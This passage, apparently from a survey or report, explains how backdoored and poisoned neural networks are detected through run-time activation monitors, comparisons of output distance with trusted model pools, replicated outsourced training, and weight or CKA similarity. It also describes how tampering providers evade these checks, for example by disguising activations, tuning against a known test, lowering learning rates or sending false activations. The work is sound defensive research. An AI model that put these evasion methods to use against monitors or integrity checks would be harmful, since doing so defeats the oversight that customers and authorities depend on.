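SENA examines only one layer, but an attack may show up more clearly in another. The early layers still represent a stop sign with a trigger as a stop sign, while the last layers represent it as a speed-limit sign, and the defender can't know in advance where in the network this change occurs. Some newer detectors therefore track how the input's representation changes across the whole network.

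One of these is TED. *TED++* (2025), which proposes a successor, explains that TED ranks the trusted verification samples at each layer by their closeness to the input, then records the rank of the first one from the class that the model finally predicts. If the model classifies a clean image as a speed-limit sign, other speed-limit signs should be among its closest neighbours at every layer. If a trigger makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the first speed-limit sign might rank fortieth at an early layer and first at the last. *TED++* argues that raw ranks can become unreliable as a test when TED calculates them in the full activation space.

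Fu, Meng and colleagues apply the same intuition to both adversarial examples and backdoors in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (2025). They call their detector, UniGuard, the first unified framework for detecting both, although three years earlier Hou and colleagues had claimed to do the same. The defender needs access to all the model's intermediate layers and a small set of clean samples, but doesn't need to know which attack to expect or whether the model has a backdoor.

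To build the detector, the defender runs the honest samples through the model and records the activations of every convolutional layer. In ResNet18, the small image classifier used in most of the tests, the first of these layers produces 65,536 numbers and the last 8,192. UniGuard condenses each layer's output to 400 numbers, so each picture yields a sequence of 18 lists. A recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, then compresses this sequence into 60 numbers. It learns by reconstructing the original sequence from the compressed version.

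UniGuard next applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the 60 numbers as a mixture of frequencies. It then trains another network to map the results for clean samples into as small a sphere as possible. The defender chooses what share of clean samples may fall outside the sphere, typically 1 to 5%. At run time, UniGuard applies the same steps to each new input and flags it if the result falls outside the sphere.

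With the permitted false-positive rate set to 1%, UniGuard detected 98.7% to 99.4% of triggered pictures across five kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. Its actual false-positive rate on clean pictures was 0.58% to 1.04%. It also detected at least 96% of adversarial examples from seven attacks. The table compares it with two specialised detectors at the same 1% setting. ContraNet detects adversarial examples by generating a picture to match the predicted label and comparing it with the input, while TED detects triggers.

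| Malicious inputs (CIFAR-10) | Detected by UniGuard | Detected by the specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one step that shifts the pixels | 97.1% | 47.9% (ContraNet) |
| PGD: many smaller steps | 97.3% | 94.3% (ContraNet) |
| JSMA: changes to a limited number of pixels | 98.4% | 18.1% (ContraNet) |
| DeepFool: a very small overall change | 97.5% | 22.9% (ContraNet) |
| Boundary: uses only the model's answers | 96.4% | 23.0% (ContraNet) |
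| Blend: a faint picture over the whole image as a trigger | 99.4% | 49.2% (TED) |
| ISSBA: a nearly invisible trigger that differs for each image | 98.7% | 55.7% (TED) |

TED came close to UniGuard on the other three kinds of backdoor, but it detected only 51.5% of FGSM adversarial examples. UniGuard also worked on speech and text, not just small photographs. At the 1% setting, it detected 99.5% of spoken digits that began with a cough as the trigger, and 97.9% of film reviews in which the attacker had inserted the word "do". The model used for the reviews had about 125 million parameters and only classified them as positive or negative, which is a much simpler case than monitoring a large chatbot.

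Most of UniGuard's detection ability comes from compressing the path as a sequence. In the hardest of the five backdoor tests, it detected 99.0% of triggered pictures with the recurrent network and 1.8% without it. Removing the Fourier transform left detection at 99.1% but raised the false-positive rate to 3.98%. It isn't obvious why the transform helps, because the 60 numbers are a learned summary with no natural order in time.

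In *NCCR*, Shi (2025) instead compares an input with a copy that has slight random noise added. The detector measures how much the neurons' outputs change, and treats a change well above the level for clean pictures as suspicious. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small disturbances have more effect. Shi expects triggered inputs to be sensitive to noise too, because disturbing the trigger should change the answer. However, Fu and colleagues describe earlier detectors that look for the opposite sign, a prediction that stays unusually confident when the input is disturbed. Which sign appears probably depends on the trigger and the disturbance. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that attackers can evade such run-time checks with triggers that adapt to each input or survive transformations.

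### Unusual but honest inputs

A picture can differ from everything in the verification set without being malicious. A stop sign covered in snow is unusual, but the model may still classify it correctly. SENA is designed to allow for this by flagging answers that are likely to be wrong instead of every unfamiliar picture. But when Ferreira and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast or colour of test pictures, blurred them, or rotated them by 25 degrees, SENA and a similar activation-based monitor rejected many correct answers. On house numbers with altered contrast, SENA scored 0.28, well below the 0.46 of the simple monitor that uses only the softmax probability.

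SENA did better on pictures from classes the model had never learned, with scores between 0.38 and 0.90. This test is easier in one respect, because the model always misclassifies such pictures, so an alarm is always justified. A rotated house number may be just as unfamiliar, but the model often still classifies it correctly.

The defender can add unusual legitimate pictures to the verification set, but this also makes attacks harder to detect. In the one-neuron example, adding a fifth representative with an activation of 9 raises the threshold from 5 to about 7.0. It also lowers the average distance of the misclassified stop sign, which has an activation of 10, from 7 to 5.8. The stop sign would have set off the alarm before, but now it passes. SENA's selection of the most typical tenth would normally exclude such a representative, which keeps the threshold low but makes false alarms on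 unusual pictures more likely.

UniGuard's low false-positive rates were measured on ordinary test pictures, so they may not hold in snow or fog. Even at a rate of 1%, a system that processes 10,000 clean pictures a day would wrongly reject about 100 of them. The rate also depends on how many trusted samples the defender has. When Fu and colleagues reduced the set to 100 pictures, the rate rose to 4%, or about 400 wrong rejections a day for the same system. A photo-sorting service could send these to a person for review, but a moving car has to respond to the sign immediately.

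### When the model itself has changed

Blocking triggered inputs is useful, but a defender can't use the alarms to determine whether anyone has altered the weights. UniGuard detected 97.0% of FGSM adversarial examples on a model with a backdoor and 97.1% on a clean one, so an alarm could come from either model. On benign images, the false-positive rate was 0.85% for the clean model and between 0.58% and 1.04% for the five models with backdoors. Until someone used the trigger, the alarms would give a defender no reason to suspect any of those five.

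UniGuard cannot detect some changes to the weights because it reads only the convolutional layers. If an intruder swapped the final-layer weights for "stop" and "speed limit", the model would classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the activations that UniGuard reads would not change. SENA might detect this swap because it would compare a stop sign's activations with the representatives for speed-limit signs. It would miss a smaller change to the final layer that altered the probabilities but not the label.

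A compressed model can similarly go undetected because compression shifts most activations only slightly, so honest pictures may stay within the threshold. A completely different model would probably trigger alerts on almost every input if the defender kept using the old records. But if the provider builds the monitor, it can record new activations from the replacement, and honest inputs will then look normal. The 2025 survey therefore recommends other measures against tampering with weights or the supply chain, including records of a model's origin and audits of its saved versions.

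An attacker can also try to disguise the tampered model's activations that the detector relies on. Fu and colleagues tested an attacker who had UniGuard's recurrent network and trained the backdoored model to make the compressed path of each triggered picture match that of its clean counterpart. With the permitted false-positive rate at 5%, detection fell from 99.6% to 89.4%, and the actual false-positive rate rose to 8.3%. The disguise lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one percentage point and required 36 extra passes through the training data.

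Fu and colleagues regard this as evidence that UniGuard can withstand informed attackers, but the result is puzzling. The attacker trained until the two compressed paths were less than 0.000012 apart, and the rest of the detector uses only those paths. If the match had held for new pictures, UniGuard should have struggled to separate the triggered ones from the clean ones. Perhaps it held only for the training pictures, or perhaps ordinary paths also lie very close together. Either way, a better disguise might succeed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may emerge and that they have no theoretical proof of the method.

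An easier option for a provider that hosts the model is to send the defender false activations. The defender could avoid relying on the provider by running each input through a trusted copy of the original model. This would catch many adversarial examples, but the copy's activations would not expose a backdoor trigger, because the original model never learned to respond to it. To catch a triggered input, the defender would have to compare the copy's answer with the provider's.

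## Measuring the distance between two models' outputs

A verifier who suspects the model rather than the inputs can send the same inputs to the suspect model and a reference model and compare their outputs. The difference is simple to calculate, but it is harder to decide how much difference is normal, because two training runs without tampering also produce models with different outputs. A verifier without an exact copy of the approved model therefore has to find out how much the outputs of untampered models usually differ.

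### Distances on one input

Suppose a reference model gives a photograph the logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and fox, and a suspect model gives it (3, 2, 0). Softmax turns the first set into probabilities p = (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the second into q = (0.705, 0.259, 0.035). Berta and colleagues tested five ways to measure the distance between two such outputs. In the table, z and z′ are the two sets of logits, cos is cosine similarity, and logarithms are natural.

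| Distance | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 1 if the top-1 labels differ, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ pₖ log qₖ | 0.447 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) | 0.173 |
| Cosine distance of probabilities | 1 − cos(p, q) | 0.046 |
| Cosine distance of logits | 1 − cos(z, z′) | 0.058 |

Both models label the photograph "cat", so label disagreement is zero, but the other four distances are all above zero. The cosine distance of the logits uses their dot product, 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 0 = 14, and their lengths, √17 and √13. The distance is therefore 1 − 14/√221, or about 0.058.

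The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly q serves as a substitute for p. Cat contributes 0.936 × log(0.936/0.705) = 0.265, dog contributes −0.080 and fox −0.012, for a total of 0.173. The order of the models matters, since exchanging p and q changes the divergence to 0.271. Cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the reference model's uncertainty, which is 0.274 here. Two identical models would therefore have a cross-entropy of 0.274 on this photograph instead of zero, and a higher one on a photograph where the reference model was less certain.

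Label disagreement requires the least access to the models but misses the most differences between them. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two models with similar accuracy can rarely differ in their labels yet have very different logits. Probabilities can also hide differences when a model is confident. If one model gives the logits (10, 2, 0) and another gives (10, 0, 2), both assign more than 99.9% of the probability to the first class. The cosine distance between their probabilities is less than one ten-millionth, but the distance between their logits is 0.038 because the models rank the second and third classes differently. This may be why Berta and colleagues found the logit distance the most reliable of the five.

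A verifier can't calculate the logit distance exactly from probabilities, because many different sets of logits give the same probabilities. If the verifier used log probabilities instead of logits, the distance in the example would be 0.038 instead of 0.058. This difference doesn't matter if the verifier treats every model in the same way, but a threshold set for one version won't suit the other.

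### Combining distances over many inputs

To get one distance between two models, a verifier has to combine the distances from all the test inputs. Berta and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the maximum and the standard deviation. The table shows how these four measures differ for two invented suspect models, each tested on ten pictures.

| Distances on the ten pictures | Mean | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
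|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 on every picture | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.02 on nine pictures, 0.82 on one | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The first model differs a little from the reference on every picture, as a model retrained without tampering might. The second is almost identical to the reference except on one picture, as might happen if a single class were changed. The mean can't separate the two models, and the median makes the second look safer. The maximum and the standard deviation are both higher for the second model, but the maximum depends on a single picture, so one odd photograph can cause a false alarm. The standard deviation misses uniform differences, since it would be zero even if the distance were 0.50 on every picture. It was still dependable overall in the experiments, probably because poisoning one class affects some pictures much more than others.

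The mean of the label disagreements is the share of inputs that two models label differently, which researchers call churn. Accuracy limits churn. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of inputs.

### Comparing patterns of answers

All five distances require the two models to have the same classes. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by first comparing each model with itself. It tests whether a developer built one model from another, possibly for a different task. The method gives a model an ordinary picture and an adversarial version of it, then measures the cosine distance between the model's two outputs. Repeating this for 100 pairs gives 100 distances, which form the model's decision distance vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

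For example, suppose that three alterations move one model's answers by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and another model's answers by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The similarity is 0.99, because each alteration has a similar effect on both models. The vector records how far each answer moved but not where. If an alteration changed one model's answer from "stop" to "yield" and the other's from "stop" to "speed limit", with equal confidence, the two entries would be the same.

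Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs in which one model derived from the other. They counted a pair as correct if it scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs of unrelated models, and 91.7% of the pairs did. In all 12 failures, the derived model was trained from scratch on the other model's answers. To turn the score into a decision, they recommended collecting similar but independently built models and using their highest similarity score as the threshold. They rejected a universal threshold because the normal range of scores differs between types of model.

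### Why honest copies differ

In an integrity check, the normal range of scores depends on how much honest training runs vary. Summers and Dinneen's retrained image classifiers disagreed on more than a tenth of the test pictures, and the rank correlation between two such models' logits was only about 0.87. Summers and Dinneen also trained a small language model repeatedly, and pairs of copies disagreed about the most likely next word 17.3% of the time. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found this kind of disagreement, called churn, among correctly classified pictures too, although there was more among misclassified ones.

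The timing of a difference in training matters to a verifier who could share a starting point with the provider. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and finished training both in exactly the same way. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights, though more pretraining made some language models less stable.

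Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced randomness. The final models varied almost as much as models trained with randomness from the start. This seems to contradict the result from Kwok and colleagues, but Summers and Dinneen kept adding randomness until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one small change and removed all other randomness. Both results suggest that honest models will be closest together if they start from the same well-trained weights and the verifier compares them after a short period of further training.

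A provider can eliminate the variation by making the computer add numbers in a fixed order, but this can slow training. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the fixed-order version of one widely used routine for training language models ran up to 37.9% slower than the ordinary version. Their improved scheduling made the fixed-order routine up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that an earlier fix for running language models reduced matrix multiplication speed by about 20%.

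The overhead of reproducible training is falling, and Qiang and colleagues describe the practice as increasingly standard in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes training software that produces bit-for-bit identical results with little loss of speed. The model's developers wanted this mainly to find faults and keep the stages of training consistent. To repeat such a run, an outside verifier would probably need the same software, data and type of hardware.

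Berta and colleagues assume that the provider can't guarantee to repeat training exactly, or can do so only at high cost. This is still reasonable for an ordinary training service, but increasingly less so for the largest laboratories. The assumption also rules out the boundary fingerprints that owners use to detect theft. Earlier work found that changing only the starting weights gives a classifier very different boundaries between classes, so an honestly retrained model would fail such a test.

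### A pool of trusted models

In Berta and colleagues' scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, orders a model, and checks it for semantic backdoors. Because the authority supplied the data and knows the training instructions, it can train its own models the same way on computers it trusts.

To see how much an honest provider's model might vary, the authority trains 14 clean models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. It also trains 14 poisoned models, each with a backdoor in one randomly chosen class. For CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues made the backdoors by adding a group of related pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, to the training data. One model, for example, learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The clean and poisoned models were both about 94% accurate on ordinary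 pictures, and the poisoned models gave backdoor pictures the chosen label about 90% of the time.

The score of a suspect model θ is its median distance from the clean models in the pool:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over all clean models θᵢ

Here, d is the combined distance over all the test inputs. With the median over the pool, one unusual clean model has little influence on the score. The authority uses the poisoned models only to choose the threshold above which it will call a model poisoned, not to compute the score. It chooses the threshold that gives the highest Youden's J on the pool.

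Suppose three clean models score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, and three poisoned ones score 0.14, 0.30 and 0.35. Any threshold from 0.15 up to 0.30 passes all the clean models and catches two of the three poisoned ones, so J is 0.67. Any threshold from 0.12 up to 0.14 catches all the poisoned models but wrongly flags one clean model, so J is again 0.67. Berta and colleagues settle such ties by choosing the range with the higher midpoint, which gives a threshold of 0.225. This rule favours the provider, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed backdoors. An authority that cared more about one type of error could replace J with a different measure.

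To estimate how well this works on an unknown model, they removed each model from the pool in turn, set the threshold with the other 27, and classified the removed model. Each published J for a standard pool therefore summarises 28 classifications.

### Five kinds of test input

The authority doesn't know what the backdoor pictures look like, so it can't simply try them. Berta and colleagues compared five sets of test inputs:

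- the training pictures
- the test pictures, which the models didn't see during training
- adversarial versions of the test pictures
- random noise
- "inverted" pictures, which a computer generates from the suspect model itself

To make the adversarial pictures, they changed each test picture in ten small steps that made the model's answer worse. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1 in total, about three times the limit in the common test of adversarial examples described earlier.

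The inverted pictures are an attempt to reconstruct the backdoor. A picture of fruit that activates "horse" should produce features unlike those of a real horse while still making the model confident that it sees one. The method starts with a real training picture of class y and records h, its activations in the layer just before the logits. It then searches for a different list of activations, ĥ, that minimises

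γ · cos(h, ĥ) − P(y | ĥ)

where P(y | ĥ) is the probability that the model's last layer gives to class y, and γ is 0.1. The first term pushes the new activations away from those of the real picture, and the second keeps the class the same. A second network then generates a picture that produces these activations in the suspect model. Berta and colleagues made ten such pictures per class and kept only those that the model assigned to the intended class with a probability of at least 0.5.

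For the model with the fruit and vegetable backdoor, the pictures generated for the "horse" class looked like fruit. A clean model has not learned to classify fruit as horses, so its outputs for these pictures should be very different from the backdoored model's. Making inverted or adversarial pictures requires the suspect model's weights, while the other three sets require only its outputs, including the logits.

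Ordinary test pictures can also reveal tampering, even though none of them contains the backdoor, because poisoning can change a model's answers to many more pictures than the ones the attacker chose. When Berta and colleagues gave poisoned models other pictures from outside the task, the models often assigned those to the poisoned class too, as if it had become a general category for unfamiliar things. Clean models also assigned unfamiliar pictures to some classes more than others, so this pattern alone wouldn't prove tampering.

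### How well the distances separated the models

The next table gives J for CIFAR-10, using the cosine distance between the logits and the standard deviation over the pictures. The columns differ in how the models were trained. Adversarial training alters each training picture to make it harder to classify, then trains the model on the altered version. The limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are the largest permitted changes to each colour value.

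| Test inputs or method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, limit 4/255 | Adversarial training, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inverted pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training pictures | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ModelDiff as the distance | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

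With 14 models of each kind, a J of 0.86 means that the check classified 26 of the 28 correctly. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) introduced K-Arm, a detector that searches for a small trigger pattern and needs no reference pool. K-Arm did very well in competitions on other backdoored models, but a semantic backdoor may have no such pattern, so its poor result here shows that it is unsuited to this attack. ModelDiff is a fairer comparison because it used the same pool and threshold method. It did about as well as the logit distance on CIFAR-10 but worse on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, it scored 0.29 on Imagenette, compared with 0.86 for the logit distance on test pictures.

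Because adversarial training generally made tampering easier to detect, Berta and colleagues advise the authority to order a model trained this way. They don't offer a theoretical explanation for the improvement. Adversarial training can make a model less accurate, but this hardly matters when the authority never intends to use the model. An unusual order might also make the provider suspect a test and behave honestly for that one customer.

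One reason to expect somewhat worse results in practice is that Berta and colleagues picked the logit distance and standard deviation after seeing how all 100 possible checks (five distances, four ways of combining them and five sets of inputs) performed on some of the same models. The best of many options usually looks better than it is. They then kept both choices fixed and tried three other network designs on CIFAR-10. Test pictures gave J values of 0.86, 1.00 and 1.00, which suggests that the result was not just luck.

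The other reason is the small number of models. For 28 correct decisions out of 28, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for J is 0.80, and for 26 out of 28 it is 0.58. A false accusation is serious for a provider, and 14 clean models are too few to estimate precisely how often one would happen. Even if none of them triggers a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 19% at the same confidence level. K-Arm's J of 0.36 has a lower limit of 0.01, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing.

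Changing the data set caused larger problems. On VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of faces, Berta and colleagues trained models to recognise 100 people and used an additional person as the backdoor. J was 0.50 with test pictures, 0.36 with adversarial ones and only 0.07 with inverted ones. Training pictures did best, at 0.71, although they had been among the weaker options on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that ordinary rather than adversarial training may explain the poor result for inverted pictures, but they haven't tested this. The backdoor may also be harder to notice because an extra face resembles the other faces much more than fruit resembles horses.

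Because the authority places the order, it can choose a task on which its check works well. But a good result on small photographs is weak evidence about whether the same provider tampers with face recognition models, where a backdoor might be more valuable.

### Providers who know the test

A provider that knows how the authority measures distance can try to keep a poisoned model close to the clean ones. To test how much this helps, Berta and colleagues assembled 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models. Fifteen of the poisoned models came from simulated providers who knew the exact method and tried to evade it. The authority's pool was larger this time, with 90 clean and 90 poisoned models, and some of its poisoned models were also designed to evade detection.

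The best J was 0.72, or 43 correct decisions out of 50, with inverted pictures. Test pictures reached only 0.48, although they had given a perfect result on the standard Imagenette pool with the same training. When the authority had a pool of just 28 models, the averages were 0.68 for inverted pictures and 0.39 for test pictures. Which inputs work better therefore depends on the opponent. Ordinary pictures are enough against a provider who isn't trying to hide, but a provider can also make a poisoned model behave normally most easily on those pictures.

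Berta and colleagues call their attack a best effort and accept that somebody may find a better one, so the 0.72 is not a guaranteed minimum. An authority could improve its chances by keeping the task secret, because a provider who doesn't recognise the order can't know which distance or data to prepare for.

### Cost and false alarms

The pool costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, and adversarial training accounts for much of this. Altering each picture in three steps makes each round of training take roughly four times as much computing as usual, so training 28 models this way is equivalent to 112 ordinary trainings. If one model costs €500 to train, the authority would spend about €56,000. It has to do this only once per task and can then test any number of providers against the same threshold, as long as the task remains secret.

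Berta and colleagues tried pools with between 2 and 40 models of each kind and found that adding models hardly improved the best performance unless the pool was very small. A larger pool would still give the authority a more precise estimate of its false-positive rate. If a service is trained on the provider's private data, the authority can't train comparable models without that data, however much it spends.

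The check can also flag a provider that planted no backdoor. A careless provider might overlook an instruction, and a dishonest one might save money by stopping training early. Either would move the model away from the clean pool, whose models were all trained exactly as instructed. Berta and colleagues argue that customers suffer from these practices too, so detecting them isn't necessarily a flaw. An alarm may be sound evidence that the model isn't what the authority ordered, but it is much weaker evidence of a deliberate backdoor, and the authority would need to investigate further before accusing anyone.

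### Using other providers as the reference

A customer who can't afford a pool can compare results from several providers instead. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide training into short stretches. One main provider does all the training, and for some stretches the customer also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers. The honest results should be close together, while each poisoned result should differ from all the others.

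The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models and looks for the tightest cluster of distances. A statistical test then determines whether enough of the main provider's distances belong to that cluster. In 15 trials with eight honest and eight malicious providers, the method classified 239 of 240 correctly. The malicious providers used different backdoors, some with nearly invisible triggers. Jia and colleagues mostly used a distance called Zest, which compares how two models label partly covered versions of the same pictures. The cosine distance of the logits also separated the two groups, but the researchers expect it to be easier to fool because it ignores how the models behave around each picture.

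Honest models vary little under this method because they share a starting point and have little time to diverge, as Kwok and colleagues' results would suggest. Each stretch of training lasted five passes through the data, out of 200 for the full CIFAR-10 training. When Jia and colleagues made the training steps ten times as large, the honest models spread out so much that the method could no longer find their cluster.

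Repeating k training steps in each of m stretches with n providers adds m × k × (n − 1) steps. In one example from Jia and colleagues, training consists of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of these with 15 additional providers adds 150,000 steps, or about 1.7 full trainings, which is far fewer than a hundred. But if a provider tampers during only one stretch, the customer has a 5 in 45 chance of checking it. Checking every stretch would take 15 additional trainings. Jia and colleagues note that later training may remove a backdoor planted early unless the provider keeps reinforcing it, and reinforcing it would give the customer more chances to catch the tampering.

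The customer also needs enough honest providers. The statistical test required about six to exceed 95% accuracy, regardless of how many malicious providers took part. The method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor, since identical poisoned models could form a tight cluster of their own. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent distance for models that generate text or pictures.

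## Comparing internal activations and weights

A verifier with white-box access can compare two models' weights or internal activations as well as their outputs. Measuring the similarity of weights or activations is useful when models may differ without tampering, for example because a model keeps learning after its approval or because two providers trained it separately.

### Distances between weights

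To compare weights, a verifier can write each model's weights as one long list and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. However, harmless retraining can lower this similarity more than tampering does. Suppose a network has a million weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. If an intruder raises one of them from 0.05 to 1.05, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.9998. If legitimate retraining instead moves every weight up or down by 0.005 at random, the similarity is 0.995. A verifier who measured the largest change to any single weight would find a larger change from the tampering (1) than from the retraining (0.005), but could miss an attack that spread small changes over many weights.

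Cosine similarity between weights also depends on the order of the neurons, even though reordering them doesn't change what the network computes. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden neurons. One neuron passes on the first input, the other passes on the second, and the output is twice the first neuron's value minus the second's. The weights, in order, are (1, 0, 0, 1, 2, −1). Swapping the two neurons changes the list to (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 2). Both networks output 5 for inputs of 3 and 1, and they agree on every other input. But the dot product of the two lists is −4 and each list has a length of √7, so their cosine similarity is −4/7, or about −0.57.

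Networks that start from different random weights may learn similar neurons in different positions, so a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that they behave differently. In *REEF*, which presents a method for proving that one language model derives from another, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rearranged the weights of three models without changing their answers. The cosine similarity with the original weights fell to zero for all three.

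Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with versions that other developers had fine-tuned. The similarity was about 0.998 after up to 370 million tokens of extra training, but only 0.025 after 1.8 billion. Training alone may not explain such a sudden drop, because another measure, based on the weights of the last two layers, still gave 0.9994 for the same model. Its developers may have added a token to the vocabulary, which would shift every later weight in the list.

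Weight comparisons work better when both models start from the same weights and train only briefly, because each neuron keeps its position. Replicated training, in which a customer has several providers repeat the same short stretch of training, meets these conditions. When Jia and colleagues reordered one model's neurons to match another's before comparing them, the distances hardly changed.

A malicious provider can still exploit the comparison by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. If small steps keep two poisoned models within a distance of 1 from the starting weights, they are at most 2 apart, even with different backdoors. Jia and colleagues found that with learning rates below 0.01, distances involving poisoned models could overlap with those of honest models, so the customer might mistake a cluster of poisoned models for the honest cluster.

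### Watching a model that keeps learning

The owner of a model that keeps learning can also compare its weights with those of a copy saved at the start. Tsibulskas, Krundyshev and Kalinin (2025) use this method to protect such models from poisoning in *Ensuring the stability of online learning artificial intelligence systems*. Their monitor compares the working model with the initial one and treats a fall in total accuracy, total prediction value or the cosine similarity of the weights as a warning sign. They report that it detected poisoned data early enough to keep classification accuracy high during targeted attacks.

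Legitimate training also changes a model's weights, so it makes sense to check other signs too, such as accuracy. If the weights change while accuracy holds steady or improves, the model may simply be learning, but if accuracy falls, the new data may be poisoned. However, a well-made backdoor hardly affects accuracy, so the owner would see only the change in weights, which legitimate training could also have caused.

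Honest changes also accumulate. Suppose each update adds a random change that is 5% as long as the original list of weights. After k updates, the cosine similarity with the initial copy is about

1 / √(1 + 0.0025k)

An owner who set the alarm threshold at 0.95 would get a false alarm at the 44th update. Measuring the size of each update separately would avoid this, but an attacker could then poison the model slowly enough to keep each update within the normal range.

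### Centred kernel alignment

Activations have the same ordering problem as weights, because corresponding neurons may be in different places in the two models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) avoids this problem by measuring how similar the activations for different samples are within each model, then comparing those similarities between models. If one model gives two photographs of cats similar activations and a photograph of a dog very different ones, a second model that learned the same task should do the same, even if it uses different neurons.

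Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The verifier gives both models the same n samples and records the activations of one layer. Centring means subtracting each neuron's average over all the samples. For each model, the verifier then takes the dot product of every pair of samples' activations, which produces an n × n matrix. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, K and L, treated as long lists:

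CKA(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the linear version. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between samples (a different "kernel"), but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

As a small example, the next table gives the activations of two neurons for three pictures.

| Model | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | CKA with the reference |
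|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons swapped and activations doubled | (4, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Altered response to picture 2 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.46 |

The reference model's neurons have average activations of 2 and 1, so the centred activations are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Their dot products form a matrix K with the rows (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The altered model's matrix, L, has the rows (5, −3, −2), (−3, 2, 1) and (−2, 1, 1). Multiplying the corresponding entries of K and L and adding the products gives 22. The squares of the entries add up to 40 for K and 58 for L, so CKA is 22 / √(40 × 58), or about 0.46.

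Swapping neurons is a special case of rotating or reflecting the activations, which leaves all the dot products unchanged. Doubling every activation makes every entry in the matrix of dot products four times as large, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. But CKA does change if only some neurons' activations are scaled.

Some older measures ignore such stretching too, along with every other reversible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that these measures can't distinguish between models when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are samples (for example, 4,096 neurons and 200 samples) and the samples' activations are linearly independent.

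Because CKA ignores scale, it can miss tampering that changes a model's outputs. If an intruder doubled all the activations in the last hidden layer, CKA would stay at 1, although the model would give more extreme probabilities. Like other checks on hidden activations, CKA would also miss a change to the final layer's weights.

### Searching for a trigger that separates two models

A backdoored model may have almost the same activations as a clean one on ordinary pictures, so comparing the two there may reveal little. In Lie Detector, Wang and colleagues search for a trigger that makes the activations of two models diverge. The models come from two independent providers, and the customer gives both the same clean data, design and training instructions.

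The search adjusts a pattern p and a mask m, which controls how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It turns a picture x into

x′ = m · p + (1 − m) · x

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a value of 0.2, the pattern has a value of 1 there and the mask is 0.5, the new value is 0.6. Using about 1,000 clean samples, the search looks for a small trigger that lowers the CKA between the two models and pushes the output towards an answer the attacker might have chosen. As printed, the paper's formula has a sign error and would bring the two sets of activations closer together, but the text makes the intention clear.

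Such a trigger may be an adversarial change that would also fool a clean model, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. To separate the two cases, the customer trains both models a little further on a tenth of the clean data and tries the trigger again. Training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, so the method flags a model if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points.

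In tests on six types of model, the trigger search alone wrongly flagged 10 to 30% of clean models. Adding the further training reduced false alarms to zero without lowering the detection rate. But a provider might evade detection by planting a backdoor that survives further training, as Gu and colleagues' sign backdoor did when a user retrained the network's final layers.

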